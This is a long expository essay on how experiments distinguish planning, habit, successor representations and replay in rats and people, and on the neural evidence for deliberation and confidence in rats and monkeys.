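Louise Goupil and Sid Kouider studied infants of 12 and 18 months. An experimenter hid a toy in one of two boxes and drew a curtain for a variable time. The infant then pointed to a box and searched it, but could not reach the toy, which was in a hidden pocket. Infants who had pointed to the right box tended to search for longer. Proust argues that if memory strength alone explained how long infants searched, search time should depend only on the length of the delay. But memories can differ in strength after the same delay, because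 an infant may pay more attention on one trial than on another. A stronger memory could make her more likely to choose the right box and more willing to keep searching it. The study shows that search time reflects something related to accuracy, but it does not show that infants evaluate their memories.

### Predictions that could settle part of the dispute

Much of the dispute is about words. The best animal experiments provide good evidence of metacognition if the term means using an internal signal to control one's own thinking, but not if it means representing one's own uncertainty. Proust remarks that many theorists would see little more than a difference in terminology between Carruthers's epistemic emotions, such as curiosity and uncertainty, and her own metacognitive feelings. Both sides think that ease or difficulty can produce a feeling that can guide a choice.

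They still make some different predictions. The table compares the claim that declining requires metarepresentation with simple versions of the other two accounts.

| Test | Metarepresentation | Sense of risk | Procedural metacognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a second task that requires mindreading impair bets and refusals? | Yes, if people use the same ability to understand their own minds and others' | No | No |
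| Does the feeling of uncertainty track accuracy when the chance of reward is fixed? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does learning to distrust a misleading feeling carry over to a new task? | Probably | Not necessarily | Yes, if the new task produces the same feeling |

The modest claim that flexible control is metacognition has no column because it is compatible with all three accounts.

In the second test, an experimenter could mark some trials with a blue border and reward three-quarters of them at random, whatever the animal answers. An animal whose uncertainty is only about missing a reward should learn to feel equally at ease on easy and hard blue trials. An animal that evaluates its own perception should still find the hard ones uncertain, and might ask to see them again. But Carruthers now accepts that animals value information for its own sake, so he could also expect them to ask for another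 look. This makes the test less decisive than it once would have been.

The third test may separate the accounts better. An experimenter could make some pictures sharper without making them any easier to classify, so that the animal feels surer than it should. All three accounts are consistent with the animal learning to correct its bets on those pictures, given enough feedback. Proust's account suggests that the animal would also be more cautious about sharp pictures in a new task with different rewards, because it has learned how far to trust the feeling. If it has learned only that answering is risky in the first task, it should be overconfident about sharp pictures in the second.

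## Does finding a new route after a change show deliberation?

The rival explanations of replanning are algorithms, so we can calculate what each would do in a given test. The tests go back to the psychologist Edward Tolman's work on rats in mazes. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik let rats explore a maze in which three paths of different lengths led to food, then blocked the shortest. According to Fakhari, Khodadadi and Busemeyer's *The detour problem in a stochastic environment*, Tolman and Honzik concluded that a learned series of turns could explain how a rat follows a familiar route, but only goal-directed behaviour could explain how quickly the rats found the detours, and with how few errors.

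After a path is blocked, a rat that has stored only the value of each action should often do worse than a rat with a model of the maze. Suppose the three paths take 10, 15 and 25 seconds, and the rat prefers the faster ones. If the block is on a stretch that only the shortest path uses, the rat can succeed without a model by taking its second favourite. But if the two shorter paths share a final corridor and the block is there, a rat relying on stored values will try the second path and meet the same block. A rat with a model could work out after one encounter that only the third path is open. A detour is therefore much better evidence of planning when the block is in the shared corridor.

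Devaluing a reward, for example by letting a rat eat grain until it wants no more, also distinguishes planning from reliance on stored values. In *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, Gershman, Markman and Otto describe a 1982 experiment in which C. D. Adams trained rats to press a lever for sucrose and separately paired sucrose with illness. The rats then stopped pressing the lever. A stored value for pressing cannot explain this, because the rats were not pressing when they fell ill. Rats that Adams had trained for much longer kept pressing.

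### People in a grid with hidden walls

Fakhari and colleagues adapted Tolman's detour for people. Participants moved a circle through a four-by-seven grid to a goal worth 100 points. They could not see the walls or penalties and had to learn about both by moving around. They lost one point for most moves, but in one cell they lost 75 points four times out of five. They practised for six blocks of trials with varying starting points and goals. Later, the experimenters blocked the best path on about a third of the trials.

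In the first experiment, a participant who reached the block had to go back one cell and choose between two other paths. The shorter one went through the penalty cell and was worth 36.8 points on average, while the longer one was worth 48. Of the 19 people in the analysis, 17 took the longer path on at least 10 of the 13 blocked trials, so they were not simply taking the shortest remaining route.

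Participants might have preferred the longer path because its penalties were certain. In the second experiment, every remaining route included a gamble, and 27 of 36 people still found the best one. But the start and goal stayed the same in all test trials of both experiments, so a participant could have tried both detours early on and then repeated the better one from habit. The third experiment makes this unlikely, because the start and goal varied and the experimenters blocked the best path only twice for each pair. Of the 32 people in that experiment, 25 chose well whether or not the best path was open.

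Fakhari and colleagues also compared 12 models of how people might have done this. They fitted each model to trials on which the best path was open, then used the same settings to predict the detours, so they could not tune a model to the detours themselves. Model-based learning predicted the detours best. Models that rely on stored action values do badly here even before the block appears, because a learner would need a separate set of values for every goal. The result is good evidence for planning over the other models in the comparison, but it is not evidence against models that were left out.

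### One change, four algorithms

A small example shows what the main candidates would do. State 1 leads to state 3 and then to state 5, which has a reward of 10. State 2 leads to state 4 and then to state 6, which has a reward of 1. A learner that has experienced both routes should prefer state 1.

The experimenter then makes one of two changes. In the first condition, the rewards swap, so state 5 is worth 1 and state 6 is worth 10. In the second, the rewards stay the same but states 3 and 4 swap destinations, so state 3 leads to state 6 and state 4 leads to state 5. The learner sees the change only on trials that begin at state 3 or 4. It then chooses between states 1 and 2, and in both conditions the right choice is now state 2.

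A model-free learner stores one number for each state, which is its estimate of the total reward that will follow. After the original training, it has stored 10 for states 1 and 3, and 1 for states 2 and 4. Each time it moves, it adjusts the number for the state it has just left. During retraining it leaves states 3 and 4 many times, and their numbers change to 1 and 10. It never leaves state 1 or 2, so their numbers stay at 10 and 1, and it wrongly chooses state 1 in both conditions.

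A learner with a successor representation stores, for each state, how often it expects to visit every other state afterwards. It stores the reward at each state separately. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the general formula for calculating a state's value from these two quantities. If M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′ from s, with later visits counting for less, and R(s′) is the reward at s′, the value of s is the sum of M(s, s′) × R(s′) over all states s′. We can ignore the discount in the example. From state 1 the learner expects one visit each to states 3 and 5, and from state 2 it expects one each to states 4 and 6.

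When the rewards swap, the learner only has to change R. State 1's value becomes 1 × 1 = 1 and state 2's becomes 1 × 10 = 10, so it correctly chooses state 2. When the destinations swap, it learns that state 3 now leads to state 6, but its stored prediction for state 1 still includes a visit to state 5. It values state 1 at 10 and state 2 at 1, so it wrongly chooses state 1.

A model-based planner stores single steps, such as "1 leads to 3", and joins them when it has to choose. After the destinations swap, it follows state 1 through 3 to 6, worth 1, and state 2 through 4 to 5, worth 10. It gets the first condition right in the same way.

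The last candidate is Dyna, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 1990. Like a model-free learner, a Dyna learner chooses by comparing stored values, but it also uses a model to update those values between choices. While resting, it can replay the step from state 1 to state 3 and adjust the value of state 1 as if it had just made the move. Suppose each replay moves a value halfway to its new target. After retraining, the targets are 1 for state 1 and 10 for state 2. One replay of each step brings both values to 5.5, and a second brings state 1 to 3.25 and state 2 to 7.75. The learner now chooses state 2 in either condition, without searching through any routes when it chooses.

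| Learner | Choice after rewards swap | Choice after destinations swap | What it does when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | State 1 (wrong) | State 1 (wrong) | Compares stored values |
| Successor representation | State 2 (right) | State 1 (wrong) | Combines stored predictions with current rewards |
| Model-based planner | State 2 (right) | State 2 (right) | Follows each route step by step |
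| Dyna, after enough replay | State 2 (right) | State 2 (right) | Compares stored values |

Devaluation changes only a reward, so it cannot distinguish planning from a successor representation, which is a stored prediction of what will follow. If Adams's rats had stored the prediction that pressing leads to sucrose, they would have stopped pressing once sucrose became repellent, without working through any sequence of events. Tolman's followers also cite latent learning, in which a rat explores a maze without food and later finds food there quickly. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models this without step-by-step planning.

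The successor representation is a serious rival explanation because it takes little computation and is still fairly flexible. Gershman (2018), in *The Successor Representation*, arrives at it by asking which representations would suit a brain with limited computing resources. A commuter who drives the same roads every day but runs different errands could manage very well with stored predictions of where each road leads, and would have trouble only when the roads changed.

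### How people cope with the two kinds of change

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers had traditionally treated success in either condition as a sign of model-based learning. Ida Momennejad and colleagues compared the two conditions. Their 58 participants watched sequences of three images that ended in different rewards. They then saw changed sequences starting from the middle image, and finally said which first image they preferred.

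People changed their preferences most when the rewards had swapped, less when the destinations had swapped, and least when nothing had changed. Purely model-free learners would not have adapted to either change, and pure planners who had learned both changes would have adapted equally well to both. A mixture of the two strategies would also have produced equal adaptation, so the difference needs another explanation.

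Momennejad and colleagues' explanation is that people combine planning with a successor representation. Suppose 70 per cent of a person's valuation comes from planning and the rest from the successor representation's stored predictions. In the four-algorithm example, she would value state 2 above state 1 by 9 points after the rewards swapped. After the destinations swapped, planning would put state 2 ahead by 9 points but her stored predictions would put state 1 ahead by 9, so overall she would value state 2 above state 1 by only 3.6. People also took longer to answer after the destinations had changed, as we would expect if they had to do more planning.

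But people might learn new destinations more slowly than new rewards. Suppose a planner thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that state 3 now leads to state 6, and the same chance that state 4 now leads to state 5. She will value state 1 at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3 and state 2 at 3.7. She will then wrongly choose state 1 because her model is outdated, even though she is planning.

To address this, Momennejad and colleagues ran a second experiment with a third kind of change, in which new rewards made the best step one that participants had previously had little reason to take. Someone who is slow to learn where steps lead should have no special trouble with this change, because each step still leads to the same place. But someone with a successor representation based on her own past choices hardly expects to visit the newly rewarding place, so she multiplies the new reward by a number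 close to zero. Participants did worse with this change than with an ordinary change in rewards, which favours the successor representation.

*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found something different. In it, 520 people did a longer version of the task, set in a virtual bar or apartment. The clearest comparison comes from 130 low-risk drinkers who searched the apartment for hidden cash. They adapted well to ordinary changes in rewards, but after a change of destinations they switched routes no more often than when there was no reason to switch. They also adapted well when the new reward was in a place they had rarely visited, which a successor representation based on their own choices should have made difficult.

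Musial and colleagues consider two explanations. People may have planned but learned new destinations slowly, or they may have used a successor representation that covered all the routes equally, as if they had been choosing at random. Participants could have formed such a representation during the first four trials, which made them take every route once. The second explanation fitted the choices somewhat better, but Musial and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results and accept that the data cannot decisively separate the two.

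Musial and colleagues also point out that their participants answered faster after a change in destinations than after a change in rewards, which is odd if they were planning. Momennejad and colleagues found the opposite, but their participants partly adapted to the new destinations, while those in Musial and colleagues' study hardly adapted at all. Someone who hasn't taken in a change may see nothing to reconsider and answer quickly. The fast answers are therefore evidence against planning on those trials, but weaker evidence about how the same people chose when they succeeded.

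In the virtual bar, where the rewards were drinks, both high-risk and low-risk drinkers seemed to rely more on model-free values. If so, the setting can affect whether someone passes the test, and failing in one setting is weak evidence that they cannot plan in another.

### Learning while resting

Swapping destinations cannot distinguish a planner from a Dyna learner that has had time to update its values. Gershman and colleagues looked for signs of this updating in people. Participants first learned that picture A led to a green screen and picture B to a blue one. They then learned that choosing A paid 2 cents at once and choosing B paid 1 cent, and nearly all came to prefer A. Next, they made choices on the green and blue screens only, where green paid 1 or 2 cents and blue paid 10 or 25. Finally, they chose between A and B again.

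In this last phase, participants earned only the immediate 2 cents or 1 cent, so a planner who understood the rules should have stayed with A. A model-free learner should also have stayed with A, because it had never gone from B to the large rewards in a single trial. But a Dyna learner would have replayed the step from B to the blue screen and raised the stored value of B. Switching to B was therefore a mistake that could show how people had learned.

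In the first experiment, participants with no extra task chose B 12 per cent of the time before they learned about the large rewards and 56 per cent afterwards. Gershman and colleagues had some people count high-pitched tones while they learned about the rewards on the green and blue screens, which should have left less capacity for replay. Others counted tones while making their final choices, which should have interfered with planning.

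| Comparison | Share of final choices for B |
|---|---|
| Counting tones while learning about the screens, or not | 41% and 56% |
| The same comparison after 50 learning trials instead of 30 | 54% and 45% |
| Counting tones while learning, then resting for three minutes or not | 54% and 40% |
| Counting tones during the final choices, or not (first version) | 46% and 55% |
| Counting tones during the final choices, or not (second version) | 48% and 46% |

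Counting tones during learning reduced the switch to B, but extra learning trials removed the difference. Switching among people who had been counting also increased after a rest period, in which they listened to a piano piece and had nothing new to learn. Counting tones during the final choices had no detectable effect. The results were four to five times as probable if it made no difference as under the alternative that Gershman and colleagues considered. These findings fit the idea that people had already done the processing needed to switch before they had to choose.

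Planning could still explain some of the results if participants wrongly thought that reaching the blue screen was still worth something in the last phase. The experimenters had told them at the start to take the second screen into account. In the second version of the final experiment, the instructions said that rewards did not depend on second-stage choices, but people kept choosing B nearly half the time. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out planning with a mistaken model. They point out that people who switched more did not take longer to choose, though they treat this null result cautiously.

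The competing task may also have been a poor test of planning, because remembering that B leads to the blue screen takes very little effort. A participant could have remembered this once and then repeated her choice. Tone counting would be more likely to interfere with a longer chain of steps.

A three-minute rest also gives people time to think. While the Prokofiev played, a participant might have said to herself, "B goes to the blue screen, so I'll pick B if they ask me again." Counting tones later would not stop her from acting on that decision. The experiment is therefore better evidence of when people updated their preferences than of whether they did so by automatic replay or conscious reflection.

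### The two-step task

Swapping rewards or destinations gives the experimenter only a few informative choices from each person. The two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, provides hundreds. In one version, a participant chooses between a red and a blue spaceship. Each ship flies to the planet of its own colour 70 per cent of the time and to the other planet otherwise. She may win a reward on either planet, and the chances of winning change slowly over the session.

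Suppose she takes the red ship, lands on the blue planet, which is unusual for that ship, and wins. A simple model-free learner will be more likely to take the red ship again, because taking it led to a reward. A planner will favour the blue ship, because it is more likely to reach the blue planet. If she now estimates the chance of winning as 0.7 on the blue planet and 0.5 on the red one, the blue ship gives her a 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64 chance of winning, and the red ship 0.56.

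When the red ship lands on the blue planet instead of its usual one and the player wins nothing, a planner should take the red ship again. Researchers therefore check whether people repeat their choice after a win on the usual planet or a loss on the unusual one, and switch more often in the other two cases. A successor representation would produce the same pattern, because it can store the 70 and 30 per cent landing probabilities as predictions. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that habits can also produce it.

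One difficulty is that a learner's preferences at the start of a trial are related to what happens next. In an invented example, one planet pays off 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, for a long stretch of trials. A model-free learner has gradually come to prefer the ship that usually goes to the better planet, and takes it on 75 per cent of trials. For clarity, suppose that it ignores the result of the latest trial.

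A win on the usual planet then mostly follows the choice of the better ship. A win on the unusual planet more often follows the choice of the worse ship, because that is how the worse ship reaches the better planet. The learner will probably take the better ship next time whatever has happened, so it repeats its choice after 71 per cent of wins on the usual planet but only 46 per cent of wins on the unusual one. It repeats its choice after 46 per cent of losses on the usual planet and 71 per cent of losses on the unusual one. The learner therefore produces the same pattern as a planner, although it has no model and isn't responding to the latest result.

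Researchers can correct for this by accounting for which ship was better at the time. In the example, the learner repeats its choice of the better ship 75 per cent of the time after every kind of trial, so the apparent planning disappears. Akam and colleagues confirm that correcting the analysis can alleviate the problem.

The other example is harder to deal with. A learner might treat the latest planet and result as a cue, and learn a habit for each combination, such as taking the blue ship after a win on the blue planet or a loss on the red one. Suppose again that one planet pays 80 per cent of the time and the other 20, and that each is equally likely to be the better one. After a win on the blue planet, the blue planet has an 80 per cent chance of being the better one. The blue ship then wins about 57 per cent of the time and the red ship about 43. A model-free learner can discover this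 by trial and error, without representing where the ships go.

Four such habits reproduce the planner's pattern exactly. Akam and colleagues found that such strategies also look model-based under more sophisticated analyses. The risk of mistaking habits for planning is greatest after a lot of training, because the habits take many trials to learn. A person who understands from the instructions where the ships usually go, and shows the pattern in her first few dozen trials, is less likely to be relying on these habits.

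Ross Otto and colleagues found that people doing a version of the two-step task behaved more like simple model-free learners when they had to do a demanding second task at the same time. This is evidence that the planner's pattern usually takes mental effort, but the effort need not go into planning. The sophisticated habits require the learner to remember the last planet and whether it won there, and a second task could disrupt that memory. A more direct test would swap the ships' usual destinations and tell the participant about the swap. A planner could adjust on the next trial, while someone with the four habits would keep making the old choices until she had learned from new rewards.

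### Designs that separate the explanations

We can use likelihoods again to see how much these designs help. Suppose each of the four algorithms in the earlier example starts with a probability of 25 per cent. Suppose also that an algorithm that should pass a condition does so 90 per cent of the time, and one that should fail passes 10 per cent of the time by luck. If a subject adapts to the swapped rewards, the probability of model-free learning falls to about 4 per cent and the other three rise to 32 per cent each. If the subject also adapts to the swapped destinations, the successor representation falls to about 5 per cent, and planning and Dyna rise to 47 per cent each.

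Suppose the experimenter allowed no rest before the choice in either condition, and this cut Dyna's chance of passing each one to 30 per cent. The same two passes would then raise the probability of planning to 81 per cent and leave Dyna and the successor representation at 9 per cent each. This calculation assumes that the two results are independent and that the subject uses only one algorithm, though people may use more than one. A group's average score may also fall halfway between success and failure because half its members plan and half do not, so researchers need to look at individual results as well.

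Removing the rest period is difficult in practice, because replay could take place between trials or in the second or two before a choice. Experimenters can more realistically vary the length of the rest period and see whether performance improves as it gets longer, as Gershman and colleagues did. They can also vary the time allowed for the choice. If a person has to search along each route when choosing, a tight deadline should hurt her performance more on long routes than on short ones. Someone comparing stored values should be about equally quick on both.

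The timing of a competing task matters for the same reason. A task given at the moment of choice should interfere with planning but have little effect on values that the subject has already updated. A task given during retraining or rest should interfere with replay. It might also stop the subject from learning the change, so the experimenter has to check that the subject has learned it. In the four-algorithm example, she could start the subject at state 3 or 4 and see whether it expects the new outcome. Without this check, she couldn't tell whether a failure after the destinations swap came from a successor representation or from poor learning.

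The experimenter should give most weight to the first choice after a change, before any feedback. If a rat takes the right detour on its tenth attempt, it may have learned the detour by trial and error.

### From planning to deliberating

Suppose a subject passes all of these tests. It adapts at once to new rewards and destinations, takes longer to choose when the routes are longer, and does worse when a second task interrupts its choice. The best explanation would be that it computes the value of its options from a model when it chooses. That fits psychologists' definition of deliberation, but a satellite navigation system also compares routes using a map, and few people would say that it deliberates.

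People usually mean more by deliberation than finding a new route. A commuter who hears that the bridge is closed is aware of considering the ring road and can explain why she took it. She can also wonder whether she has thought about the problem for long enough, or question the goal and decide to work from home. A replanning task normally fixes the goal and leaves only the route to decide, so a subject can score perfectly without any of these abilities.

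In another respect, the tests are narrower than the ordinary idea of deliberation. If the commuter hears about the closure on Sunday evening, she might compare the other roads, settle on the ring road and drive that way on Monday without thinking about it again. She has deliberated, but a test for computation at the moment of choice would class her with a Dyna learner. A person might also adopt the four habits in the two-step task on purpose, after working out that they would save her from calculating. An experimenter would need to know how she came to have the habits to find out whether she had deliberated.

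Experimenters can test some of the missing abilities separately. They could ask people to explain their choices, though people are often wrong about their own reasons. With animals, they could increase the penalty for a mistake while keeping the routes the same, and see whether the animal takes longer to choose. An animal that judged its own thinking to be inadequate would have good reason to keep thinking when a mistake would be more serious. But an animal that simply slows down around large rewards would also take longer, so the test would need controls to rule this out.

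## What can brain recordings and interventions add?

A planner and a Dyna learner can make the same choice after a change, but only the planner works through the routes when it has to choose. Recording from an animal's brain as it chooses might therefore distinguish the two explanations when its behaviour fits both.

Researchers can decode information about an animal or its surroundings from its neural activity, but this does not show that the animal uses that activity to guide its behaviour. A technician can tell how hard a computer is working from the heat of its case, though the computer makes no use of the heat. To show that behaviour depends on a signal, researchers have to interfere with the signal and see whether the behaviour changes. Even then, they may not know what the signal represents, or whether it represents the animal's own state rather than something in the world.

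### Pausing at a junction

In the 1930s psychologists called rats' habit of pausing and looking back and forth at a junction "vicarious trial and error", which implied that the rat was trying out the paths in its head. According to Edward Tolman's account, summarised in *The hippocampus and exploration*, rats first choose at random without pausing, then pause often while their choices improve, and stop pausing once they have mastered the task. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* reports that they also pause more when the outcomes are close in value or the rewards change.

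Redish argues that the pauses reflect a search through possible outcomes. Their timing fits, because a rat has to know something about a maze before it can predict where a path leads, and it needs to predict less once it has a reliable habit. But Papale, Stott and colleagues (2012), in *Interactions between deliberation and delay-discounting in rats*, describe older theories that the rat is exploring, or resolving a conflict between sensory cues or between rewards. Another proposal was that rats learn to turn towards cues associated with reward. A rat that had learned only this might look both ways at a junction where both paths had led to food.

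Hasz and Redish (2018), in *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*, measured the pauses in a maze version of the two-step task. Seven rats ran 26,481 laps, each with two left-or-right choices. Every route led to food after a delay, and the delays changed slowly during a session. A mixture of model-based and model-free learning fitted the rats' choices better than either alone.

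The rats paused and turned their heads most in the first ten or so laps of a session. At the first junction, they paused less the more often they had repeated the same choices. At the second, repetition made no difference, but they paused more when their first choice had led somewhere unexpected. Hasz and Redish suggest that the pauses at the second junction reflect an interrupted routine. We would expect such pauses if rats deliberate when a habit stops being reliable, but a rat that was merely surprised might also stop and look around.

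### Decoding a path the rat has not taken

The best evidence for Redish's interpretation comes from the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. It contains place cells, each of which fires mostly when the animal is in a particular place. Researchers record where each cell fires as the rat runs through the maze. They can then calculate which place would make a given brief burst of activity most probable.

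Suppose a rat is standing at a junction. One of its place cells is most active at the junction, another in the left arm and a third in the right arm. Each fires an average of 20 times a second in its own location and once a second everywhere else. In 50 milliseconds, the left-arm cell fires twice and the others are silent. If the cells fire at random around these average rates, this pattern is 400 times as probable in the left arm as at the junction or in the right arm. The decoded position is therefore the left arm, although the rat has not moved. If the decoded position moves further down the arm over the next few moments, researchers call the sequence a sweep.

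Johnson (2008) found that place cell activity which had looked like noise often formed coherent sequences of this kind. At junctions the decoded position moved ahead of the rat, and this was associated with vicarious trial and error. Quanta Magazine describes later work by Loren Frank's group, in which cells representing the left and right paths fired alternately as a rat approached a junction. The two sets of cells never fired together, although one might have expected them to if they only marked the place where the paths met.

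Decoding this activity identifies only a place. The rat might be considering each option in turn, as it appears to be, but it might also be remembering earlier visits or just attending to those parts of the maze.

The difference matters for replay, another kind of hippocampal activity, in which place cells fire in rapid sequences, often while the animal is resting. Anna Gillespie, Frank and colleagues found little evidence that replay matched the rat's next move. It more often matched places where the rat had recently found a reward (Simons Foundation, 2021). Frank suggests that replay updates a map that another part of the brain could later use to plan. A Dyna learner does something similar, but it would also update the values of actions.

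In *Interplay between hippocampal sharp wave ripple events and vicarious trial and error*, Papale, Zielinski and colleagues (2016) found that rats showed less vicarious trial and error when they had more sharp-wave ripples at the reward site. Replay occurs during these bursts of hippocampal activity, so perhaps replay after a reward leaves the rat less to work out at the next junction, though the correlation alone cannot establish this.

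### Sweeps that need no plan

Sweeps also occur when a rat has no decision to make. Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, studied them in the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. As a rat moves, sweeps alternate between the left and right of its heading. Each occurs within a single cycle, lasting 125 to 250 milliseconds, of a brain rhythm called theta. Vollan and colleagues suggest that the alternating sweeps sample the space ahead, whether or not the rat has been there before. In an M-shaped maze, entorhinal sweeps alternated at the corners and along the central corridor as well as at the junction.

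If sweeps always alternate, they will look like a comparison of the two arms whenever a rat reaches a junction. *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* tests this with a simulation. The simulated sweeps went straight out to the left and right, regardless of the maze's shape. But when the researchers applied the usual decoding method to simulated place cells on or near a T-maze, the sweeps seemed to run down its left and right arms. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* shows that a fairly simple network can produce the alternation without predicting or comparing outcomes, if cells that have just fired become temporarily less active.

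More recent experiments give Redish's interpretation better support. Mesa (2026), in *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate*, reports three studies suggesting that the brain samples left and right by default but directs its sweeps towards a goal when the animal has one. In one, rats chased food dangling from a string. Their sweeps narrowed towards the food, and when a rat lost track of it, the sweeps turned towards the food before the rat did. In another, rats crossed a honeycomb of platforms that did not always let them move in the direction they wanted, but their sweeps still seemed to point towards the goal. In the third, rats that had learned where to find water showed sweeps towards those places as well as the usual left-right alternation.

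Default sampling cannot easily explain sweeps that point at a goal. But a sweep towards a goal may not be part of a comparison between routes, and a rat working out how to get round an obstacle should also consider the detours. Edvard Moser, who worked on the string experiment, is tempted to call the process attention. He thinks it may help with planning over short distances, but how it connects to longer-range planning is still unknown. A more direct test would be to disrupt only the sweeps towards one arm and see whether the rat chose that arm less often, or chose it without taking account of what was there.

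### Switching off parts of the brain

Damage to the hippocampus affects both how rats pause and how accurately they choose. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, gave rats a task in which the location of the reward kept changing. Rats with lesions chose less accurately. Healthy rats paused and looked around more before finding the new location than afterwards, but rats with lesions did not. *Dorsal, but not ventral, hippocampal inactivation alters deliberation in rats* reports that the effect on pausing depends on which part of the hippocampus researchers switch off.

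Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2017), in *Dorsal hippocampus contributes to model-based planning*, tested planning more directly. They trained rats on a two-step task in which the animals poked their noses into small openings. They then used the drug muscimol to silence neurons in either the dorsal hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain. According to *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry*, silencing either area reduced the model-based pattern in the rats' choices.

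This shows that the pattern depends on both areas, but it doesn't show that both are used for planning. Well-trained rats may have been using habits that look like planning in this task. Those habits rely on memory of the last trial, which losing the hippocampus could impair.

Other tests of planning do not depend on the hippocampus in the same way. When Laura Corbit and Bernard Balleine damaged the hippocampus in rats that pressed levers for food, the rats still responded almost normally to changes in the food's value, although the hippocampus may matter briefly after an animal first learns such a task. A rat with a damaged hippocampus could therefore pass one standard test of goal-directed behaviour and do badly on another, which is a reason to doubt that the two tests measure a single ability.

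### A value signal that serves learning

The orbitofrontal cortex contains neurons whose activity varies with how much reward an animal expects, and silencing the area makes rats' choices look less planned. The animal could use these reward expectations to compare its options or to learn from the result of its choice. Silencing the neurons for a whole session would disrupt both uses, so it cannot distinguish between them.

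In *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022) used the two-step task to separate these possibilities. A rat picks one of two choice ports. One leads to the left outcome port 80 per cent of the time and to the right one otherwise, and the other does the reverse. The rat cannot choose which outcome port to enter, and it may get water there. Suppose it expects water 70 per cent of the time at the left outcome port and 30 per cent at the right. The choice port that usually leads left is then worth 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and the other is worth 0.38. A planner chooses by comparing the values of the choice ports, 0.62 and 0.38, but learns by correcting its expectations for the outcome ports, 0.7 and 0.3.

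To make these corrections, the rat needs to know what it expected. If it moves each estimate halfway towards the latest result, water at the left port raises the estimate for that port from 0.7 to 0.85, while water at the right port raises the estimate there from 0.3 to 0.65. The same drop of water should therefore change an estimate more when the rat expected it less.

In recordings from six rats, orbitofrontal activity was clearly related to the values of the outcome ports but only weakly to the values of the choice ports. Miller and colleagues then used light to briefly silence the area in nine rats. Their model reproduced the resulting behaviour when they disrupted the use of expected value in learning, but not when they disrupted its use in choice. They conclude that the orbitofrontal cortex sends information about expected outcomes to a learning process elsewhere in the brain.

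The rats may still have been planning, because the model that fits their behaviour combines learned outcome values with knowledge of where each choice leads. Adding model-free learning did not improve the fit, although it did in Hasz and Redish's maze. But the results changed the function that researchers could reasonably assign to the orbitofrontal signal. If they had stopped after decoding the values and finding that planning suffered without the area, they might have concluded that the signal was used to compare options, when it was an input to learning.

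The correction may not apply to every task. Miller and colleagues cite experiments in which silencing the orbitofrontal cortex after learning prevented animals from using what they had learned about a devalued reward, which suggests that the region has a role in choice. They also warn that timing alone cannot fully separate learning from choosing, since an animal may reconsider an old experience when it chooses, or decide in advance when something surprises it.

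### Neurons that track confidence

In 2008 Adam Kepecs and colleagues reported that many neurons in the rat orbitofrontal cortex fire in the pattern that models of confidence predict. The rats smelled a mixture of two odours and went left or right depending on which was stronger. The choice got harder as the mixture got closer to half and half.

To see what the models predict, we can represent each smell as a number. Positive numbers favour the left port and negative ones the right, and the further the number is from zero, the more confident the rat should be. Suppose that an easy mixture averages 2 and a hard one 0.5, but each sample seems different to the rat because of noise with a standard deviation of 1. When the rat correctly goes left, the average distance from zero is about 2.1 for the easy mixture and 1.0 for the hard one. When it wrongly goes right, the averages are about 0.4 and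 0.6. The rat should therefore be more confident about easy mixtures than hard ones when it is correct, but less confident about them when it is wrong, because it usually gets an easy mixture wrong only when the smell seems close to zero.

A rat that had learned only which mixtures are hard should be equally confident after right and wrong answers to the same mixture. The observed difference between right and wrong answers counts against this explanation, but a rat that had learned how often it gets water when a mixture smells a certain way to it would show the same difference.

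Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, recorded from the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, while monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. On some trials, the monkeys could take a small certain reward instead. The University of Washington reports that, at every level of difficulty, the monkeys were more accurate when they turned down the certain reward than when they did not have the option. This was true even when they saw exactly the same dots again, so they must have been using something other than the display.

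The activity of the same neurons reflected both the direction the monkey was coming to favour and how certain it was. This suggests that a brain can produce a confidence signal without a separate monitor, because the decision process already contains the information. In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) found that, shortly before the monkey reports its choice, parietal neurons also carry information about whether that choice is correct. They show that this information could produce the patterns of confidence seen in people, but not that the monkeys used it.

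### Waiting without the orbitofrontal cortex

Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, tested whether behaviour depends on the area where Kepecs had found his signal. The rats bet time on their answers by waiting at the port they had chosen, where water came after an unpredictable delay if the choice was right and never if it was wrong.

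The longer the rat waits in vain, the more likely it is to have been wrong. Lak and colleagues worked out when it should give up. Let C be its confidence when it arrives, τ the average delay before water comes and κ the rate at which it could earn rewards by leaving. The best time to leave is

τ × ln[C/(1 − C) × (1 − κτ)/(κτ)].

If τ is 1.5 seconds and leaving would earn a reward every 7.5 seconds, κτ is 0.2. A rat that is 90 per cent sure should then wait about 5.4 seconds, and a rat that is 60 per cent sure should wait about 2.7 seconds. In both cases the rat leaves when the chance that it was right has fallen to 20 per cent.

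Ten rats behaved much as the model predicted. They waited longer when they were right, and easier mixtures lengthened their waits after correct answers but shortened them after errors. They spent about the same time smelling easy and hard mixtures, so they could not have learned much about their accuracy from how long they had taken.

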